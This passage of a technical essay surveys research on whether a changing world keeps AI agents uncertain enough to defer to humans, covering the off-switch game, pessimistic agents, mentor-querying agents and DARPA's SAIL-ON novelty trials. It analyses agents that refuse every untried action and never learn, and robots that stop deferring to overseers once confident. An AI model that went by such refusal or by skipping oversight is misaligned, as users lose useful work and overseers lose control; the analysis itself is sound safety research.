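Asking for help also stays valuable, because there is always another untried switch to propose. By the formula from the off-switch game, a robot gains 0.083 a step by proposing one to a human who knows the switch's value. This gives the robot a lasting reason to defer, which the argument from a changing world needs, but it requires a human who knows the values of endlessly many switches. The agent also knows from the start that the switches exist and how their values are distributed, so realizability holds and the environment contains nothing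 new that the agent hasn't modeled.

### What a worst-case agent does

We can use Zhu and Van Roy's numbers to illustrate a pessimistic agent, though they do not analyze one themselves. Suppose an agent values every switch at two standard deviations below its estimate, as the pessimistic riverboat pilot did with the depth.

1. An untried switch counts as −3 and a switch that is off counts as 0, so the agent leaves every untried switch off.
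2. The rewards carry no information about switches that are off, so the agent's beliefs stay the same.
3. It faces the same choice at the next step and makes the same decision.

The agent never earns or learns anything. Planning ahead does not change this. It could plan to try a switch once and keep it on only if it proves good, but in the worst case the switch is worth −3, so the agent would lose 3 and earn nothing afterward. If its designers had first shown it some good switches, it would keep those on and refuse all the others.

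The pessimistic agent stays cautious only because it has stopped learning. The endless supply of switches isn't the cause, since the agent would refuse a single unknown switch forever for the same reason. An agent with no pessimism would also refuse if it cared only about the next reward, because an untried switch is worth −1 on average.

Economists have found milder forms of this effect in models of people who face ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a decision-maker who assumes the worst can buy evidence before betting. If the ambiguity is large enough, she buys none, because in the worst case it would reveal little. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) finds that aversion to ambiguity has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the payoff of trying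 the unknown option, whatever the agent believes about that option. In AI research, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) gives a pessimistic agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration.

### Novelty for an observer

Zhu and Van Roy treat open-endedness as a property of the environment, but their measure also depends on what the designer knows at the start. If the designer already knew every switch, there would be nothing to learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes this dependence explicit. It defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if that observer finds its products both novel and learnable.

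Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product that appears at time T after studying everything up to time t. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. To an observer who stops studying, some future product is always harder to predict.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. More study always helps.

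A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the new ones.

Observers can disagree about whether the same system is open-ended. A person who reads a series of ever harder Wikipedia articles may find it open-ended until their memory is full. After that, they forget what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. A Go program that improves by playing itself can keep surprising and teaching human experts, but an oracle that knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues argue that the definition is still objective once the observer is fixed, and they suggest that all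 sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree.

Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting any better at earning rewards. The drifting sandbar raises a further difficulty for the argument from a changing world. It is both novel and learnable if the observer uses squared error. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that stops taking readings should expect a squared error of 1.1 in predicting tomorrow's reading and 11.1 in predicting the reading 1,000 nights ahead, and every extra reading it takes lowers the later errors. The sandbar is therefore open-ended even for an agent that knows its rule of change perfectly and is no more uncertain this year than last. Novelty here compares the distant future with what the observer knows now, so an observer that keeps taking readings may never be very uncertain.

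### Agents too small for their world

An agent with limited memory can remain uncertain even in a world whose rules never change. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment as nonstationary for an agent if new observations indefinitely keep providing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. The same environment might be stationary for an agent that remembered everything.

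Kumar and colleagues give the example of a row of 32 cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule, called Rule 110, sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbors. A neural network sees 16 of the cells and must predict their values up to 16 steps later. Although nothing is random and the rule never changes, the network does best on the longer predictions if it never stops learning. Doubling its size roughly halves its error on those predictions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that limited memory does not always make continued learning useful. If every part of the past is equally informative, an agent with a full memory may lose nothing by ignoring new observations.

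How much memory an agent needs depends on how much there is to know. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, review a result by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover about a coin that lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time. An observer with S memory states, who updates them by a fixed rule after every toss, cannot push its long-run error rate below

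1 / (1 + 1.5^(S−1)).

An observer with 8 memory states, or 3 bits, will be wrong 5.5 percent of the time however many tosses it watches. The best design is a counter that moves up after heads and down after tails and seldom leaves either end, but an unlucky run of tosses occasionally carries it to the wrong end. An observer with unlimited memory would almost never be wrong after 1,000 tosses.

An opponent can make this much worse. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an opponent who watches the observer's memory choose the coin's bias before each toss, within set limits. If the opponent can choose any bias from 55 to 65 percent in one case and from 35 to 45 percent in the other, their formula gives an error rate of about 20 percent with 8 memory states.

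These errors shrink quickly as memory grows. Against the ordinary coin, 16 states reduce the error rate to 0.2 percent, and if an outside clock counts the tosses for the observer, three states are enough to make it as small as one likes. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, find a similar pattern for an agent that estimates a number from noisy readings. If the number has variance V, perfect memory would leave a variance of P, and the agent can retain B nats, its smallest possible squared error is

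P + e^(−2B)(V − P).

If the number never changes, P falls toward zero as readings accumulate. An agent that can retain one bit is then left with a quarter of the original variance, and one that can retain ten bits is left with about a millionth. Memory limits matter much more when the agent must divide its memory among many quantities. Wen and colleagues show that such an agent should give no memory to the quantities it has least to learn about, so it learns nothing about them.

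In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that every agent is in this position, because an agent that is part of its world is always smaller than the world. They propose a goal called interactivity, which rewards an agent for complex behavior that it can still learn to predict from its own past. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, yet its pursuit of this goal kept creating new things for it to learn.

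If an agent's uncertainty comes from limited memory, its designers can reduce it by building a larger agent. Kumar and colleagues want test environments where this always works. In the simplest case, an agent with ten times the capacity would have a tenth of the error. An agent that is careful only because its memory is small would then become less careful with every increase in size.

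## An agent that asks a mentor when unsure

The pessimistic agent at the control panel with infinitely many switches learned nothing because it never tried one. A mentor could try switches for it, and the agent could learn from the results while staying pessimistic. Cohen and his co-author Marcus Hutter designed such an agent and proved what happens to its caution over time.

### A worst-case plan and a rule for asking

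The agent starts with a list of world-models. Each one is a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. The list can be infinite, and it could include every world that a computer program can simulate. The agent has Bayesian beliefs about these models and about a list of hypotheses on how the mentor chooses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

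1. It takes world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a set share β of its belief.
2. For each plan, it finds the model in this leading set under which the plan earns least. It prefers the plan with the best worst case, and the reward in that worst case is its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world.
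4. If the mentor would earn more than the pessimistic value plus a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose the riverboat agent assigns a 70 percent probability to the sandbar being deep, 25 percent to its being shallow, and 5 percent to a flood having blocked both the bar and the detour. Crossing earns 0.9 if the bar is deep and 0.1 if it is shallow. The detour earns 0.5 in both cases, and neither route earns anything after a flood. An agent that maximizes its average reward would cross. With β at 0.6, the pessimistic agent's leading set contains only the deep bar, so it crosses. With β at 0.9, the set also includes the shallow bar, so the agent takes the detour, which has the better worst case. With β at 0.96, the set also includes the flood, so every plan has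 a worst case of zero and the agent asks the mentor.

The agent with β at 0.9 also asks sometimes. If it is sure that the mentor would cross, it has a 70 percent chance of drawing the deep bar and finding that the mentor would earn 0.4 more than the agent's worst case. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks 14 percent of the time.

### Why the asking fades

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads always gives twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

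The environment may change over time and depend on its whole history, but this doesn't make the agent keep asking the mentor. Each world-model covers an entire history, changes included, so one hypothesis can be that a river moves its sandbar every spring by some rule. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses. As evidence accumulates, all the models in the leading set come to predict correctly what will follow from the agent's actions. The agent's worst case is then close to the truth, so the agent expects to gain almost nothing by asking the mentor.

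A standard bound shows how such an agent runs out of surprises. Let w be the probability that a Bayesian predictor gives the true environment at the start. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that its total expected error, added up over all time, is at most

ln(1/w).

The error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is an excess error because it excludes mistakes that even someone who knew the true probabilities would make.

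The reason is easiest to see in a world without chance. The predictor's probability for the whole sequence of events is an average over its hypotheses, and the true hypothesis alone contributes w, so this probability can never fall below w. It halves each time something happens to which the predictor assigned a probability of 50 percent. If w is 2^−100, that can happen at most 100 times.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound as K ln 2 for a world with a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that world. If K is 100, the bound is 69 nats. On average, the error can then exceed 0.01 on fewer than 7,000 steps, however long the agent runs and however much its world changes.

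In practice this limit may be too large to matter. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and describing a realistic world would take far more. With a million bits the limit is about 693,000 nats, which allows a very long series of surprises. If the unknowns are continuous, like the bias of a coin, the limit also grows with the logarithm of time, as in the linear bandit.

Real systems also only approximate the ideal predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected loss is within η bits of the ideal. Its extra error is at most proportional to η when averaged over all environments by prior weight, but in a single environment with prior weight w it can be proportional to η/w. If w is 2^−100 and η is a millionth of a bit, η/w is about 10^24. An approximate predictor can therefore do well on average and still fail for a very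 long time in an environment with a low prior weight. In Li and Teng's worst case, the predictor gives even odds after an improbable sequence of events, so it is still unsure. But a similar construction makes it confidently wrong, and then an agent relying on it would have no reason to ask the mentor.

### Caution about what has never happened

The agent's reluctance to do anything unprecedented does last. Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause a given event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

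The proof gives the true world a twin that is identical until the event happens and pays zero reward forever afterward. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a constant fraction c of the true world's. While the twin is in the leading set, any plan that causes the event at once has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

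(1 − β) / (c · w).

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is 2^−100 and c is 2^−20, a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β to be below about 10^−38. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a long time, so that the true world gains probability before the agent takes over. If that probability reached one half, 1 − β could be as large as five in a billion.

The agent's uncertainty about the twin is epistemic, and it is permanent because the agent never runs the experiment that would resolve it. It would last just as long in a world that never changed. The resulting caution applies equally to harmful and harmless events, so the agent would be as reluctant to cause the first cure of a disease as the first outbreak.

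The same proof covers some surprises that come from outside. Suppose something unprecedented appears in the agent's observations, so that the event counts as having happened whatever it does next. The corresponding twin then gives every plan a worst case of zero, so the agent asks the mentor. The argument from a changing world depends on this response, but each twin can prompt it only once. If rewards continue after the event, the agent rules that twin out for good. Only a limited number of twins can ever have enough probability to enter the leading set, so the agent eventually stops asking.

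*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee with a simpler agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a large loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this one does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex.

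Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and halts at exactly that moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. "The first time the river runs dry" needs only a short program, while an ordinary Tuesday in the agent's tenth year needs a longer one. At highly novel moments, the agent's predictions become ambiguous and its pessimism determines what it does. But there are only about 2 million programs of 20 bits or fewer, and each halts at most once. So even if the world produces new things forever, at most about 2 million moments can be novel enough to have a program that short.

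The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn what the mentor knows. The chance of starting such a period at step t is t^(−1/3), or 1 percent at step one million, but the periods grow longer over time. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, the schedule in the paper's main theorem leaves a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion. This decline is too slow for one person to serve as mentor throughout.

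### When an agent must keep asking

Bayesian agents with such long lists of hypotheses need far more computing power than anyone has. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that don't need such lists. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The agent never observes them, so it can learn only from the mentor.

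The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another.

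Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks a question in at least 90 percent of the sections, so it can only guess there. About 450,000 of its guesses are wrong, and in a typical version of the construction each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

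In this world, the input distribution and the safe actions never change, but there are more independent facts than the agent has asked about. The theorem also establishes only how often an agent must ask to be safe. It does not show that an agent in such a world would notice how little it knows.

The second result is positive. The agent's query rate and its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero as the run gets longer, under three main assumptions:

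- **Local generalization.** The mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for some constant L. A dose that a doctor chooses for a patient of 70 kilograms, for example, should be almost as safe for one of 71.
- **A fixed mentor.** The mentor follows the same policy throughout. The risks themselves may vary from step to step, but only to the extent that the mentor's old advice remains nearly safe.
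- **Learnability.** The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. The rule "stop the boat if the river is above a certain level" belongs to a class of dimension 1, because no such rule stops at the lower of two levels and sails at the higher.

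The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor at random times. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any earlier answer about an input close enough to the current one. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the harm each mistake can do.

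A hostile world makes learning harder. A finite VC dimension is enough if inputs are reasonably spread out, but an adversary who chooses each input exactly might keep picking river levels between the highest at which the mentor has sailed and the lowest at which the mentor has stopped. For such adversaries, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that rules of this type fail because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can still come to ask rarely for some classes that fail this condition, but it is not known whether this is true of all of them.

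*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, extends the positive result to worlds in which actions have permanent consequences. It gives the example of a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can learn which is which only by trying one and risking permanent low reward, but this agent can ask a mentor. In the model, there can be infinitely many states, nobody resets the agent after a mistake, and the agent must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Its average loss compared with the mentor and its query rate both still go to zero.

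The query rate may fall extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the rate after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, the bound after a million steps is 3 percent for one number, 53 percent for ten and 93 percent for a hundred. With ten numbers, it would take 10^22 steps to reach 10 percent. These are upper bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would improve them considerably. Without such data, an agent in a detailed world could need its mentor almost constantly, even if the world never changed.

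The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters usually carry similar risks, but the agent must treat them as different if the risk jumps at 3 millimeters. The researchers compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

The agent will need to keep asking its mentor in the long run only if at least one assumption behind these positive results fails, and even then it might not ask.

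| Assumption | How it might fail | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is among the agent's hypotheses | Something happens that no hypothesis describes | Settle on a wrong hypothesis and stop asking |
| The mentor's policy is learnable | The right action depends on endless unrelated details | Ask in visibly unfamiliar cases and guess in the rest |
| The mentor is fixed | The mentor's standards change | Follow outdated advice until a new question exposes the change |
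| Similar situations call for similar actions | A tiny difference makes a safe action fatal | Treat the situation as familiar and act |

An agent with the wrong hypotheses, or the wrong idea of what counts as similar, needs help but reports no uncertainty, like the pilot who believed that the sandbar never moved.

### What an answer is worth

An agent that does remain uncertain may still have no reason to ask. In the off-switch game, the robot's gain from letting the human decide on an action of value u equals

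E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1, the value of asking depends on the standard deviation as follows.

| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Chance that the human vetoes | Value of letting the human decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.00003 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.3 cuts the value of asking by a factor of about 2,500. If asking a question loses the agent a thousandth of the action's expected value, asking is worthwhile only when the standard deviation is above about 0.41. The lasting uncertainty on the drifting sandbar is about 0.31, which is too low for asking to be worthwhile.

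Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a version of the formula for a human who makes mistakes. If the belief has mean m and standard deviation s, and the human allows an action of value u with probability π(u), the incentive is

Δ = s² · E[π′(u)] − |m| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The first is the benefit of decisions that depend on the action's value.

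A human might allow an action 99.3 percent of the time when it is worth 1, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 0.2. If the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot still gains about 0.07 by deferring to this human. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, it would lose about 0.01 by deferring, so it acts without asking.

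Designers could keep the robot asking by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but that makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

All of these calculations cover a single decision. Repeated interaction matters most for lasting caution, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences, leaves that case open.

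### Overseers who know no more than the agent

The table of values assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states this assumption in its description of the game. But the overseer may know no more than the agent, as with the unknown mushroom.

Under the same formula, if the agent's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the human's information would remove half the variance, letting the human decide is worth 0.025. If the information would remove only 9 percent, the value is 0.00003, the same as for an agent with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a fully informed human. A human with no extra information adds nothing, however uncertain the agent is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler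 an off switch.

One reply is that a mentor does not need to understand the danger. Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know a safe action, not recognize every catastrophe. A river pilot who doesn't know the depth over a sandbar after a flood can still drop anchor. This works as long as a safe action exists and the mentor knows it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

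But if dropping anchor is always safe, the agent could do it without asking anyone. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this case, partly because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. The agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy trained on familiar inputs, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. An agent that always follows the policy on its first step, no matter how unfamiliar the input is, can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious agent tries the policy only on inputs that are close enough to the familiar ones. If all inputs come from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero.

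But if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain. It learns nothing by abstaining, so it never gets better at telling safe inputs from dangerous ones. In a world that stayed entirely unfamiliar, this agent would remain cautious forever but never do anything useful.

A better reply is that human preferences change too. An overseer may want something different this year than she did last year, and she usually knows what she wants better than the agent does, even if she knows no more about the world. The agent therefore has a continuing reason to ask her.

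This only works if the agent expects preferences to change. An agent that assumes the mentor's preferences are fixed will keep applying old answers. If preferences drift slowly, the agent may stay too sure of them to find asking worthwhile. People may also have no settled preferences about things they have never encountered. And people's preferences are clear in many dangerous situations, for example when a boat might sink.

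Preferences that change too freely can make it impossible for an assistant to do well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers a human who has more possible preferences than actions to signal them. If the preference in each round can depend on the human's and assistant's earlier play, then in some games every learning method does worse than the best strategies in hindsight by a fixed amount per round. This loss is at least one sixth of a point per round with two possible signals, and at least 0.41 with ten. The assistant always has more to learn about what the human wants, but the human's signals don't give it enough information.

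## Agents tested on secretly changed rules in the SAIL-ON program

The proofs about asking a mentor assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded experiments designed to violate that assumption. Its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) program gave agents familiar games and tasks and then changed the rules without telling them.

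Researchers often design both an agent and its test, so they know which surprises to prepare for. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that SAIL-ON separated the two jobs. Ten teams built agents, six other teams evaluated them, and a firewall kept the planned changes secret from the builders. Each agent had to work in several domains, such as Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. The changes had to be secret to be real surprises, but the secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify.

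### What a trial measured

The program sorted changes into eight types: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, a change in interactions could make players lose a piece whenever they capture one. A change in the environment could push every piece forward one square every three turns, and a change in events could return captured pieces to the board after a delay.

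A trial starts with the ordinary rules. The rules then change at a point the agent isn't told about, and the change lasts until the trial ends. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of 40 games of Monopoly with a change from game 10 onward (*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, 2025). Boardwalk and Park Place normally share a color, and a player must own both before building on either. If Boardwalk gets its own color, its owner can build there at once, and an agent that understands the game should try to exploit this.

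The main measures were:

- **Correct detection:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has entered and not before.
- **Delay:** the number of games or days between the change and the report, counted only in trials with correct detection.
- **False positives:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one.
- **Reaction performance:** the agent's performance after the change, divided by the performance of a standard, non-adapting agent before it. If the standard agent wins 65 percent of ordinary games and the tested agent wins 78 percent of changed ones, the score is 1.2.

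Detection and reaction need separate scores because an agent can do well at one and badly at the other. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise. A world novelty is a state of the world that differs from every earlier one by more than a set threshold. An observation novelty differs in the same way in what the agent's sensors deliver. An agent novelty is an input that the agent cannot match to any state it knows. Regret separately measures how much worse the agent's action is than the best available one. A change can therefore be new in the world but invisible to the sensors, or the sensors can pick it up but the agent treats it as familiar. In either case, the regret may be large or zero.

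One example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An agent that chooses its pushes by simulating the physics does just as well when gravity or the pole's length changes within reasonable limits, even though its simulation still uses the old values. Its predictions are wrong, but they still lead it to the right push. A steady sideways force on the cart, however, changes which push is right, so the agent performs worse as the force grows.

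### Monopoly with altered rules

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one of the program's Monopoly evaluations. This evaluation used three broader groups of changes: new classes of objects or actions, new attributes such as different rents, and new representations such as a rearranged board. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The agent won 76 percent of its games under ordinary rules.

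| Change | Trials with correct detection | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, easy | 40% | 71% |
| New classes, medium | 47% | 65% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 29% |
| New attributes, easy | 90% | 70% |
| New attributes, medium | 90% | 94% |
| New attributes, hard | 75% | 62% |
| New representations, easy | 52% | 75% |
| New representations, medium | 32% | 78% |
| New representations, hard | 32% | 82% |

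The agent's win rate was only weakly related to how well it detected changes. With the hard changes in representation, it failed to detect the change correctly in two thirds of trials, yet it won more often than under ordinary rules. Across the nine rows, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.17.

This pattern arises partly because some changes do more damage than others, and the agent wins often under a mild change whether or not it detects it. But the pattern also appears within a single category of change. On the hard new classes, the agent detected 48 percent of changes and won 29 percent of its games, while a rival that detected at most 24 percent won 43 percent.

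The agent's builders attribute its robustness to how it values a position. It relies on few fixed numbers and uses attributes such as rents, some of which it can read directly from the board. It also rejects any move that would take its cash below a set reserve or leave it unable to pay the highest rent it could owe in the next round. It applies this rule on every turn, whether or not it has detected a change.

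The system in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) stores the rules of Monopoly as a network of facts, such as the price of each property, and reports a change when a fact no longer holds. It found 73.8 percent of the evaluators' changes and produced no false positives. When it missed a change, its win rate did not always drop. In a separate test, the researchers chose changes that were bound to matter, raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting their rent to zero. The agent's win rate fell from about 48 to about 25 percent and recovered only after retraining.

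*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent that predicts the next state of the board and compares it with what actually happens. For example, if a player with $500 pays the usual $50 fine to leave jail, the agent expects the player to have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, the agent searches for a fine that would explain the difference and concludes that the fine is now $23. Outside evaluators ran at least 600 tournaments with more than 60 different changes. In eight of nine categories, the agent detected every change without a false positive.

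Noticing and adapting to changes also helped this agent win. Depending on the type of change, it won 82 to 90 percent of games with the part that handles novelty and still won 68 to 76 percent without it, a difference of 7 to 17 percentage points.

In the ninth category, the agent missed 20 percent of changes because only certain actions revealed them. One change affected only a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, and the agent might never collect the full set. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes the general problem as dormant drift. If the old world and the new one produce the same observations under the agent's usual behavior, the agent can tell them apart only by doing something it would not normally do. A cautious agent tends to miss such changes because it avoids unfamiliar actions.

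### A smart home whose occupant changes

A system that interprets noisy sensors has a harder task than a Monopoly agent, which can check a surprising observation against known rules. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested OTACON, a system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognize what a person at home is doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. Each trial covered 200 days. A change began at a random point between days 30 and 50 and lasted for the rest of the trial.

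OTACON works in four steps:

1. It builds a probability model of ordinary life in the home.
2. It calculates how surprising each new record is, as −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to record x.
3. It looks for a lasting shift in this stream of surprise, since a single odd record may mean nothing.
4. When it finds a shift, it estimates when the change began and retrains the activity classifier on data from that point on.

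The table gives averages over 90 trials for each type of change. The last column compares accuracy in the first 20 days after the change with a standard classifier's accuracy before it.

| Change | Correct detection | False positives | Delay in days | Early accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors switched on | 17% | 0% | 103 | 1.03 |
| Occupant's routine shifts | 94% | 3% | 13.5 | 0.82 |
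| Different occupant | 90% | 2% | 6.5 | 0.79 |
| Sensors in one room fail | 17% | 1% | 95 | 1.04 |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 9% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 36.5 | 0.98 |
| Occupant pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 19 | 0.91 |
| Daily life speeds up | 22% | 0% | 48 | 1.03 |

OTACON's signal separates harmful changes from harmless ones fairly well. It correctly detected 87 to 94 percent of the changes that lowered early accuracy to 0.91 or less, but at most 22 percent of those that left it above 1. On average, 3.3 percent of trials had a false alarm during about 40 ordinary days, or roughly one false alarm every three years. A common method that monitors error rates for increases gave false alarms in 76 to 100 percent of trials, even after tuning.

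However, this signal depends on feedback about mistakes. After each prediction, the test environment gives the system its accuracy so far that day, and Holder, Eaves and colleagues credit much of OTACON's success to monitoring the classifier's outputs and performance. Mislabeling an activity does little enough harm that the system can learn from it, unlike eating the deadly mushroom.

OTACON's flag also works as a request for help. The system receives correct answers only after raising it, and for at most half of its decisions. The researchers compared OTACON with a classifier that received answers at the same rate from the first day and retrained daily, whether or not anything had changed. Like the riverboat agent that always assumes drift, this classifier never had to detect a change. It did slightly better than OTACON on three types of change and worse on one. But a home produces between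 a few hundred and more than 1,000 decisions a day, so somebody would have to supply hundreds of answers every day. Detection is useful here mainly because nobody has to do that work until something has changed.

### Coping without noticing

Holder, Langley and colleagues conclude from the program that "reaction performance does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection." Some agents never adapted and still coped, because their approach did not rely on the details that had changed. Several teams built agents that could describe what kind of change had occurred, but this did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt.

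Robust agents are useful, but they do not support the argument that a changing world keeps an agent uncertain and therefore cautious. When the world changes, a robust agent carries on as before because its old behavior still works, and its uncertainty does not rise. If a later change makes that behavior dangerous, the agent has no warning, because it notices no difference between that change and the harmless one.

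The agents that did notice changes had little reason to become cautious. SAIL-ON rewarded agents for getting back to winning games or labeling activities correctly, and none of its measures counted stopping or declining as a success. The Monopoly agent that works out the new jail fine needs only one surprising observation to find the exact amount. It then corrects for the change, which removes the uncertainty. OTACON asks for answers after it flags a change, but it still names an activity for every record. The most cautious behavior in any of these agents is probably the Monopoly player's cash reserve, which its designers wrote in by hand and which doesn't depend on detecting a change.

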